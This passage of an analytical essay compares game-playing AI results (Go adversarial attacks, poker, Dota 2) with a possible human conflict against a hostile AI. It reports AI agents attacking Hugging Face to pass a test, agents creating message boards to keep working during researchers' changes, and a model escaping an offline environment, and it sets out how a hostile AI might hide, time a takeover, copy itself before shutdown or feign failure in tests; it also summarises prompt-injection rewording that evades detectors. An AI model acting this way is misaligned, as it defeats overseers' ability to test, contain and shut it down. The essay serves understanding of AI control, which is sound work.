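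Both calculations are rough because it is so uncertain how many rating points a piece is worth. Still, they suggest that "700 points above the best human" is a reasonable figure for slow games and much too low for fast ones. They apply only to Leela as it plays now. Nobody knows how much better a perfect odds player would do, since it would need perfect knowledge of both chess and human weaknesses.

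Vinding is right that there is some limit. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, wrote a month before it that the best humans, given an extra knight, would still beat Leela at classical speed. He guessed that the most an engine could ever give them in an even match was between two pawns and a knight. Members of the Leela team expect it to reach rook odds one day. Kaufman's estimate of a 2600 rating at knight odds leaves the very best players ahead for now. If they are still ahead in ten years, an extra knight and a few hours to think will have been enough to offset an enormous advantage in skill.

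### The value of humanity's extra queen

We can't tell from these results whether humanity's extra resources are worth a pawn or several queens. titotal accepted that the experiment provided very little evidence about this. A 30% advantage in people would not be enough, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered. titotal also thought that the more intelligent side would benefit from secrets, new technology and betrayal, which don't exist in chess. On the other hand, the imbalance in resources could be far greater than in any odds game. An AI that people caught early might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on humans for its electricity and hardware, and intelligence would be little help against a missile already heading for its servers.

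One reader replied, much as MIRI does, that a hostile AI would hide until it was sure of winning. The reader also pointed to strategy video games, where designers often give the computer extra resources at higher difficulty levels and human players still beat it reliably. The amount of material that makes up for a gap in skill therefore varies from game to game, and there is no particular reason to think chess resembles a conflict with an AI more than other games do.

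Chess players can measure how much an extra queen helps because both sides can count the pieces, no piece changes sides, and people can play the same odds thousands of times. The Leela programs had played more than a million games by December 2025. Even so, experienced players badly misjudged how much extra material a strong human needed, because the engines they knew had not been built to exploit human mistakes. People estimating how large an advantage humanity would need over a hostile AI have no such record to check their estimates against, and might have to rely on experience with AI systems that were not trying to win.

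## What chance and hidden information do to a skill gap

Odds games change how many pieces each side has, but both players still see the whole board and chance plays no part. Timothy Lee objected to the chess comparison on the grounds that generals see much less than chess players do and that battles rarely go as planned. On this view, war is more like poker, in which a beginner sometimes beats a professional. Programmers have worked for decades on games with dice, hidden cards and hidden pieces, and the results show how much chance and hidden information protect weaker players.

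### Dice

Backgammon players race their pieces round a board according to dice rolls, and they need skill to choose how to use each roll and when to offer to double the stakes. In July 1979 Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, lost an exhibition match 7–1 to a program called BKG 9.8, eighteen years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, the program's developer, Berliner (1980), concedes that Villa was the better player. When he gave the program each of Villa's 80 real decisions, it chose the same move 51 times, a clearly better one once and a clearly worse one seven times. The program also had somewhat better dice rolls in the match, and a lucky finish to the third game saved it from two serious mistakes.

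Berliner thought a good intermediate player would have about a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class player in a match to 7 points, and a much smaller chance in a match to 25. We can estimate the difference by ignoring doubling and treating each point as a separate contest. A player who wins 44% of the points will then win about a third of 7-point matches but only about a fifth of 25-point matches.

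BKG relied on rules that Berliner wrote and tuned by hand. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built a much stronger program that learned mainly by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the game's outcome from any position. The program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, it adjusted the network to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, and at the end of the game, to bring the last estimate closer to the actual result. Over hundreds of thousands of games, the network learned to recognise good positions earlier and earlier.

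TD-Gammon lost 13 points in 51 games against top players in 1991, and 7 points in 38 games in 1992. A later version lost by a single point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the program surpassed even the best human players once it could look a few moves ahead. Tesauro thinks the dice helped it learn because they produced a wide variety of positions, which kept it from repeating the same few lines.

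Backgammon experts adapted to TD-Gammon by copying it. For 30 years they had played opening rolls such as 4-1 by moving a piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon's analysis rated a safer move higher, a few players tried it in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared. This made people better at backgammon, but they could learn from the program only because its developer let them see its analysis.

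Even a hundred games of backgammon might not show which player is better. In 1998 TD-Gammon lost a 100-game series against Malcolm Davis by 8 points. According to a later analysis, the program lost an estimated 0.05 points a game through poor moves and Davis lost 0.18, but the program had lost 32 points in one game after a badly judged double.

### Playing well without seeing the cards

Poker has hidden information as well as chance. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, the players share up to five more, and they can bet as many chips as they have. If a player bets only with good cards, the opponent soon learns to fold, so even the best players have to bluff.

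A small example shows how often. Suppose that the pot holds 100 chips and that Anna has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. She bets 100. If Ben calls, he risks 100 chips to win 200, so he breaks even when a third of Anna's bets are bluffs:

200 × 1/3 − 100 × 2/3 = 0

If she bluffs more often than this, Ben should always call, and if she bluffs less often, he should always fold. At exactly one in three, calling and folding give him the same average result. Knowing her strategy perfectly would not help him, because she decides at random when to bluff.

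A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average however the opponent adapts, provided the players alternate seats.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built a program called Libratus that approximates such a strategy. It began by playing simulated hands against itself, choosing actions at random. After each hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and added the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chose actions with high regret more often. If the program bluffed too much, its simulated opponent called more, bluffing became less profitable and the program bluffed less. Over very many hands, its average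 strategy approached an equilibrium.

The full game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a computer to visit even once. Libratus therefore treated similar situations alike, for example by responding to an opening bet of $101 as if it were $100. As a hand progressed, it recalculated its strategy for the remaining rounds in much finer detail.

In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in this form of poker played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days, looking for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, Libratus identified the opening-round bet sizes they had used most and computed better responses to some of them. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes this as using the humans' ability to find weaknesses. By adapting, the professionals exposed weaknesses that the program could then repair.

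Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets at the start of each hand. Someone who folded every hand would lose 75 per 100 hands, about five times as much as the professionals lost.

### How long luck lasts

Results vary enormously from hand to hand, and the published figures let us estimate by how much. Brown and Sandholm report a P value of 0.0002, which means that a margin as large as Libratus's would be very unlikely if the two sides were equally good. This puts the margin about 3.6 standard errors above zero. The standard deviation of a single hand is then

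0.147 × √120,000 / 3.6 ≈ 14 big blinds

After n hands, the stronger side should be ahead by about 0.147n big blinds, while luck typically shifts the result by about 14√n. Skill therefore adds up faster than luck does. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, the weaker side's chance of being ahead is

Φ(−0.147√n / 14)

| Hands | Expected lead of stronger side (big blinds) | Typical effect of luck (big blinds) | Chance that weaker side is ahead |
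|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 140 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 443 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1,470 | 1,400 | 15% |
| 120,000 | 17,640 | 4,850 | about 1 in 7,000 |

The last row roughly restates the published P value, and the first is a rough estimate because one or two huge pots can decide a session of 100 hands. Luck and skill have about equal effects after 9,000 hands, which the four professionals played in a day and a half. If the skill gap were smaller and the win rate half as large, reaching that point would take four times as many hands.

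Luck also makes it hard for the weaker side to notice that it is weaker. In the table, it still has a 37% chance of being ahead after 1,000 hands, and a side that is ahead has little reason to change how it plays. Researchers also struggle to tell which side is better. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) notes that matches between people and programs had lasted for days without a statistically clear winner, even when the margin was large. Its method estimates how much of each result came from lucky cards or from a known player's random choices, and subtracts it. Using this method, *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, gets as much precision from 5,000 hands as from about 150,000 uncorrected ones. The method needs at least one player's exact strategy, which people in a real conflict would not have.

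### More than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will break even. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate one reason with a game in which players choose places round a ring and try to be as far apart as possible. Players can be evenly spaced in infinitely many ways, so if each player chooses a place based on a different arrangement, two of them might end up side by side.

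Their next program, Pluribus, did well at six-player poker without this guarantee. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. Even after a correction for luck, the first figure had a standard error of 2.5, so it is good evidence that Pluribus was better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

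In the first experiment, the professionals knew which player was which and could track Pluribus's habits from hand to hand. Pluribus did not try to adapt to them. Brown told Discover that it beat elite players even when they had time to observe its strategy and adjust. But the players could not team up against it, as several weaker parties in a real conflict might.

### Hidden armies

A poker player has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, mostly soldiers of different ranks, in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and a piece's identity usually stays hidden until it fights. For years programs played no better than amateurs. In 2022 a program called DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, according to its developer, Google DeepMind (2022). Like Libratus, it learned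 an approximate equilibrium by playing itself, but it did not search ahead during play. Physics Today describes games in which it took a disadvantage in pieces in exchange for an information advantage about those that remained.

The best human players were ahead until *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos. Its developers trained a network to guess the identities of hidden pieces, using games of self-play in which the true identities were available. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these guesses to generate plausible versions of the opponent's army, tries possible moves against each version, and favours the moves that do best overall. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts had used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

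Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more major titles than any other Stratego player, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He had time to prepare between games, received $100 for each win, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against it and won two.

Secrecy seems to help weaker Stratego players somewhat. Good players must choose many moves at random, so weaker ones beat them more often than in chess. Sokota and colleagues report that the best players usually win by very small margins. Niemeijer scored 15% of the points, which corresponds to an Elo deficit of about 300. In chess, the same score would probably reflect a smaller difference in understanding.

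Programs have since surpassed people at other games with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, present a program that is significantly stronger than the best humans at a form of chess in which players see only part of the board. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for a fast online war game. Players expand across a map, see only their own territory and the squares next to it, and win by capturing the enemy's base. The program ranked first for ten consecutive weeks, but people won a fair number of games:

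| Human opponents | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest player | 256 | 26% |
| The second of the two strongest players | 50 | 36% |
| All players rated 100 or more | 158 | 30% |
| All players rated below 80 | 346 | 12% |

Even players with ratings below 80 won about one game in eight, whereas ordinary players never beat Stockfish on equal terms. Luck mostly averages out over a series here too. With a 26% chance of winning each game, the strongest human would win a best-of-eleven match only about 4% of the time.

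The program can also work out much of what is hidden on the map. Straka and colleagues found a part of its network that seems to track the likely position of the enemy base. They divided the map into patches of nine squares. After the two armies had met, but before the program had seen the base, this part pointed to the right patch or one next to it on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing. The clues include the publicly displayed size of the enemy's army and possibly the lack of an attack so far, since a nearby enemy would have arrived by now.

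In all these games, both sides hide the same kind of information, and the programs are better than people at hiding their own and guessing their opponent's. Secrecy can protect a weaker side much better when the stronger side has no secrets. A competent amateur who could see Libratus's cards would probably beat it. Developers who could reliably read an AI's plans would have a similar advantage, and so would an AI that could read its developers' messages.

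### One contest or many

The more separate contests there are, the less luck would protect people from a hostile AI. A gradual loss of control could involve millions of trades, contracts, hacking attempts and efforts to persuade officials. Even if sceptics are right that nobody can predict the result of any one of them, or events several years ahead, an AI with a small average advantage would still gain money and influence overall.

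Playing many contests may not even out luck. If a thousand trades all depend on the same interest-rate decision, they are more like one hand of poker than a thousand. Copies of an AI that share a mistaken belief would tend to lose together. An AI with few resources could also go broke, unlike the players in the Libratus match, who started every hand with $20,000.

A sudden takeover attempt is more like a single hand or a short match. Luck then helps whichever side is weaker at the time, which could be the AI. An AI with a one-in-three chance of winning, like Berliner's intermediate player, would be extremely dangerous if people could never recover from losing. People would also have to defeat every later AI that tried to take over.

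An AI might also be able to choose when to act. A good poker player folds most weak hands and bets heavily on strong ones. MIRI predicts that a hostile AI would similarly hide until it could strike decisively, a strategy that would leave people little chance of a lucky escape. But poker players who wait too long lose their chips to the forced bets. Waiting would be risky for an AI too, because its developers might discover or replace it, or a rival AI might act first.

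Suppose a hostile AI would have a 60% chance of success if it acted this year and an 80% chance if it acted next year. If it has a 10% chance of being stopped in the meantime, its chance of success after waiting is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so it does better to wait. If the risk is 30%, that chance falls to 56%, and it does better to act now. Waiting is better only if the risk is below 25%. Frequently inspecting and replacing AIs could therefore force a hostile one to act before it was ready, which would give people better odds than if it could wait safely.

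The calculation assumes that the AI cares only about whether it eventually takes control. If it expected to do fairly well under human control, it would have more to lose and might never try. If it expected its developers to replace it the next day, it might try even with a very small chance of success, like a poker player who bets their last few chips on a mediocre hand. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to get past a test showed no sign of waiting for better odds, and an AI whose goals last only as long as its current task has little reason to wait.

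## Whether weaker players can find and keep exploiting an engine's weaknesses

The professionals who tested Libratus with unusual bets found weaknesses, but the program repaired some of them overnight. Most game programs do not learn during a match, so a person who finds a consistent mistake can keep exploiting it until a developer fixes it, even if the program is far better at everything else.

### Playing beyond a chess program's horizon

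Chess players had some success exploiting engines' weaknesses in the 1990s and early 2000s. Programs then searched a limited number of moves ahead and used rough rules to estimate who stood better. A program that looked five moves ahead would do nothing about a plan that took eight moves to work. Players therefore kept the position quiet, built up small advantages slowly and avoided tactical fights, in which the programs hardly ever made mistakes. Vladimir Kramnik won two games this way against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. He later lost one game through a blunder and another after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which led to the kind of position that programs defended best. The match ended 4–4.

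Playing against a computer's weaknesses can also mean giving up one's own strengths. In his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov chose odd openings to get the computer away from its stored opening moves. He wrote afterwards that he had been playing "anti-Kasparov chess" as well as anti-computer chess.

As late as 2008, Hikaru Nakamura beat the engine Rybka in a three-minute game by keeping the position blocked. But as computers got faster, programs searched further ahead, until few human plans lay beyond their horizon. Programs with neural networks later learned to judge long-term advantages at least as well as people do. Kramnik lost to a newer version of Deep Fritz in 2006, in the last major match between a person and a chess program. In Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for chess-style programs, strong human players stayed ahead until 2015, when a program by David Wu beat them.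 Players had understood the horizon weakness all along, but they could no longer exploit it once programs had improved in general.

### The encircled group

Other weaknesses can persist even as an engine gets much stronger overall. The best evidence comes from KataGo, a Go program that Wu released in 2019. It plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

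KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacking program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that worked against this particular opponent, much as the odds versions of Leela do against people. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. They started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo because it would have learned little from losing every game. Each time it was winning often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or let KataGo search further.

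The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained the attacker again.

The second attack was much more serious. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

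The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting well beyond human strength. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is otherwise a very weak Go player. *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it twice by wide margins. Elo ratings cannot describe this, because the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, yet it loses to people whom KataGo would easily beat.

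Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same attack. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on a popular Go server. The attack also worked in the other game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a top professional would practically never lose to anyone. The attack beat other strong programs too, including Leela Zero, which lost six of nine games to Pelrine at a moderate search setting.

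In Yudkowsky's story about the overconfident amateur, Tessa argues that a weak player can neither find a master's weaknesses nor exploit them. The Go attack shows that these are separate abilities. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before a computer search found it. Once the search had found it, a person could use it.

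*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack, draws a stronger conclusion in its title, but whether that conclusion is right depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo is undoubtedly strong in ordinary games, and someone who had never heard of the encircled-group attack would have no chance against it.

### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 positions a move, using a slightly different ring.

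Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly. All three made attacks harder but failed against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo-style defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| More practice from attack positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| The same, with further positions added (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
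| Nine rounds of training against ever-newer attackers | 81% | 512 |
| The same nine rounds, different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other attackers all used some version of the ring. People see the rings as much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but a defender that had learned to handle one shape often failed against another.

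The third defence tested an explanation for this. KataGo's network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so Wu had suggested that it might assess whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack. They suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against copies of itself rarely encounters such a strange strategy.

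Stopping any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The attackers still had the advantage because they adapted last. The final defender beat every earlier attacker it had faced, but a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against it after less than 5% as much training as the defender. That attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds had made the defender somewhat harder to beat.

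The defences had probably helped more against people than against computer attackers. In March 2024 Pelrine beat a retrained KataGo network without computer help, but it was searching only one position per move. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the newer attack requires more precision as KataGo searches further, and people find it hard to learn. Pelrine could also carry out several of the ring attacks. As defences improve, though, weaker players may need a computer to exploit a weakness as well as to find it.

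Tseng and colleagues tested no version of KataGo later than May 2024, and its training has continued, so the version in use in late 2026 may be harder to beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original 97% result as an example of how vulnerable such programs can be. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of neural networks, describes the same cycle in that field, with a long series of defences that each stopped one kind of attack and then failed against another.

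*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. It keeps rewording the hidden instructions until they get past the detector, so improving the detector only leads to more rewording. The most robust defences it tested restrict where the agent may get the inputs for its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text, so a successful trick achieves less. For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many different kinds of opponent, or letting the defender keep learning while under attack.

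### Four days against OpenAI Five

In the Go experiments, a few researchers with powerful computers looked for weaknesses, but in April 2019 OpenAI asked the public to look for them in its program OpenAI Five. The program had just beaten the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. OpenAI already knew that people could exploit an earlier program that played one against one, and wanted to find out whether they could exploit OpenAI Five too (OpenAI, 2019).

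*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's Dota 2 program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the program. Excluding them, it won 99.0%. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. In all, 29 teams won 42 games.

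Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team took ten of those wins. The team won them in a row with the same strategy, which ONE Esports describes. Its players avoided fights, which the program was superb at, and spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map. They killed the program's foot soldiers before these reached the human base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby. They also escaped by becoming invisible, which the program had not learned to handle, and bought equipment for destroying the main building quickly.

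They could repeat this because OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. An OpenAI team member, posting on Reddit as nadipity, listed learning from one game to the next among people's advantages. Players shared what they learned online. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said they had catalogued every weakness but found none of the easy tricks that work against hand-written game programs. Most of the 115 players who won a game held the highest rank in Dota 2, so knowing about a weakness was apparently not enough to exploit it.

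The event also protected the program from surprises by letting players choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters. That allows 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full list. One player on Reddit argued that the program had therefore mastered only a tiny part of Dota 2. OpenAI's staff replied that in trials with more characters, the program had soon reached a decent level with most of them, but they had not trained it to a professional standard with the full list.

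### An old gambit against Leela

*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* is a player's account of beating Leela with a detailed knowledge of old openings. The player had noticed that, at knight odds, Leela does not avoid well-known opening lines, even sharp ones in which the missing knight matters a great deal. The player had neither a second program to look for weaknesses nor thousands of other people trying to find them.

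The player had published an article in 2020 about the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening that many experts consider bad for Black. It seemed more promising when White started without the queenside knight. Leela seldom began with the king's pawn move that makes this opening possible, so the player had to wait for games in which it did, and lost the first few. Eventually Leela allowed a rook sacrifice that the American champion Paul Morphy had devised in the 1850s. The player won, but took dozens of moves to finish an endgame with three extra pawns.

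This is a much weaker result than Pelrine's. The player won once, after several failures and with an extra knight, which does not show that they could do it again at will. But it shows how a person can adapt without calculating as well as the machine. The player tried many positions, remembered which ones went well and relied on Leela to repeat its choices.

### Best and dependable performance

Current AI models also have weaknesses that repeat. In the test of easy questions described earlier, Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four, each with one original and three close variants. They asked every question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a family four times.

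| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |

The last column shows what the models can do at their best, and the one before it shows what a user can depend on. For someone looking for weaknesses, it also matters whether the mistakes are random. If GPT-6.2 Astra made mistakes at random on 2.2% of tries, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). If it always got the same 2.2% of questions wrong, the figure would be about 91% (0.978^4). The actual figure is 92.4%, close to what repeated mistakes would produce, so an opponent who found one of those questions could count on the model getting it wrong again.

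Many models can also share a weakness, as many Go programs did with the ring. In one family of spatial reasoning puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they nearly always solved the other three. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise, and someone could deliberately write puzzles that cause these mistakes.

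The questions overstate how often models fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong. People also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right without tools. They did best at reading pictures and worst at logic and arithmetic, where the models did best. Not every mistake is worth exploiting. KataGo loses the game when it misjudges a ring of stones, but miscounting coffee mugs has no such consequence for a model.

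### Which conditions would hold in a real conflict

The players who succeeded against Go, Dota 2 and chess programs could lose as often as they liked, and the programs did not learn from their own defeats. The Go researchers could also query KataGo's network directly and used a second AI to search for weaknesses.

Against an AI that needed to win only once, people would first lose their free retries. A human team with a single game against OpenAI Five would have had about a 1% chance of winning, even if its strategy would have worked well by the tenth attempt. People would have to make their failed attempts beforehand, in tests. KataGo was useful for practice because it always tried to win, but tests of a hostile AI that was waiting for its chance would reveal little about how it fights. They might still reveal weaknesses that it could not easily hide or did not know it had, such as the model's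 errors with pictures.

It is less clear whether the opponent would stay fixed. Developers usually release an AI model with fixed parameters, so a flaw in its perception can last until the next version. But a model can change its behaviour without new parameters, as the OpenAI agents with the message boards did by passing messages. An AI that controlled its own training could go further and, once it noticed an attack, train itself to resist it, as Wu trained KataGo. People could delay this by keeping a weakness secret until they needed it. KataGo's developers, for example, could not defend it against the ring until someone had used that attack.

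Access is the condition most likely to hold, at least at first. A company that develops an AI can read its parameters, copy it, freeze the copies and run them in any situation it can simulate, which is more than Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The company would lose much of this advantage if the AI escaped and kept training elsewhere. An AI trained to attack it would not have to be generally capable, since a program that loses to novices beat KataGo. But it would be harder to tell whether an attack had worked than it is in Go, where the rules determine who has won, because a hostile AI might only be pretending to fail.

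The Go experiments also suggest that an attacker has a large advantage if it can practise against an opponent that changes slowly. An AI might have this advantage over people, because banks, power companies and governments often take months or years to change their procedures. It could rehearse against simulations of them and look for a mistake that they make every time, and it would not need to be better than people at everything to find one.

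## Options that exist in open conflict and not in a game

A chess player who can find no weakness in an engine has to play on or resign, but a side that is losing an open conflict can also seek outside help. Sceptics think this makes chess a poor guide to a conflict with an AI, however good AI becomes at planning. But people could use such options only if they noticed the danger in time, and most of the options also require agreement among many people or physical access to something the AI needs.

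### What a losing side can do

A side that expects to lose a battle can refuse to fight it. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Roman commanders mostly avoided large battles with him in Italy, and he stayed there for another 13 years without winning the war. People could similarly refuse to let AI systems control power grids, weapons or payments, so that even a system that outwitted everyone would gain little. Agreeing to do this would be difficult, because every hospital and power company would have to give up some convenience, while any competitor that used AI anyway would save money. They would also have to refuse early, because an organisation cannot easily go back once it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

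Recruiting allies takes agreement too. Britain had no realistic way to defeat Germany alone in 1940, but by the end of 1941 it was fighting alongside the Soviet Union and the United States. Governments that faced a hostile AI might set aside their disputes in the same way. However, the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war only after Germany and Japan attacked them. An AI that never openly attacked anyone would give its opponents much less reason to unite.

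In 1812 the Russians made victory worth less to Napoleon. They gave up Moscow, most of the city burned, and he found that holding it would neither feed his army through the winter nor make the tsar negotiate. A side can also change the stakes by making an offer. People might promise a hostile AI something it wants, so that it has more to lose by attempting a takeover. They would first have to find out what it wants, and the AI would have to believe they would keep their word.

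A threat of shared loss can work even against a far stronger opponent. A small state with a few nuclear weapons can deter a large one, because the large one cannot be sure of stopping every missile. People could similarly threaten, at great harm to themselves, to destroy the data centres and chip factories that a hostile AI would want to keep. For this to work, they would need physical control of the means of destruction, and the AI would have to know about the threat and be unable to prevent it from being carried out.

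People could also destroy what the AI depends on. By 1944 German night fighters had radar that could see through the foil strips, but Allied bombers attacked Germany's synthetic fuel plants, whose output of aviation fuel fell by about 97% between April and September. Better radar was no help to an aircraft without fuel. An AI needs electricity and computers, and someone with the keys to the building can cut the power without understanding the AI. But that person has to know which building it is and get there before the AI has copied itself to others. Officials might also hesitate if hospitals and banks relied on the same servers.

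Finally, people can ban the activity, as MIRI wants governments to do with the development of superintelligence. A ban has to come before somebody builds the dangerous system, and it needs wider agreement than the other options. It also needs inspectors, because a government can sign a ban and break it in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Large data centres are easier to find than secret laboratories because they use so much electricity, but this advantage would shrink if developers learned to build dangerous systems with far less computing power.

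### Eleven days at OpenAI

AI developers can stop play by pausing their models, and OpenAI has already done so on a small scale. In September 2026, one of its research models gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company also stopped running these models with tools and decided to train a replacement for the model involved.

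A pause like this is better than stopping a chess clock, because it stops only one side. OpenAI's engineers used the time to find the cause and add barriers, while the paused models could not respond. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had been able to keep working while researchers made changes, and they found a second way to set up a message board.

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about the problem within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had required staff to pause the activity after an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

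OpenAI has built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into every program. If the control system breaks down, the research models stop too.

The faster shutdown matters because it gives a model less time to copy itself elsewhere. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a computer can send about 1,100 gigabytes in two and a half hours, which is roughly the size of some of the largest models that anyone can download. In 35 seconds it can send about 4 gigabytes. The model in September had a narrow connection and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question, not to copy itself.

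This was close to the easiest possible case. OpenAI controlled the computers the model was running on and could decide to stop without asking anyone, and the model was trying to complete its task rather than to survive. The pause is therefore good evidence that a developer can stop a system that is not resisting, and will sometimes do so despite the drawbacks. But it is weak evidence about a capable opponent, which would have good reason to avoid setting off the alarm, or to behave well until it had copies somewhere else.

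Shutting down an AI system would also be harder once people depended on it. OpenAI's employees use new models for ordinary work before the public can, and 日本時事新聞 reports that models at this stage have access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. The people who would have to order a shutdown might already be relying on the model to do their jobs.

### Getting others to stop

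OpenAI's pause did not stop anyone else's models. The company had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, and it wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitored work needs about 20% more computing. A competitor that skipped monitoring could therefore run about 20% more AI on the same computers.

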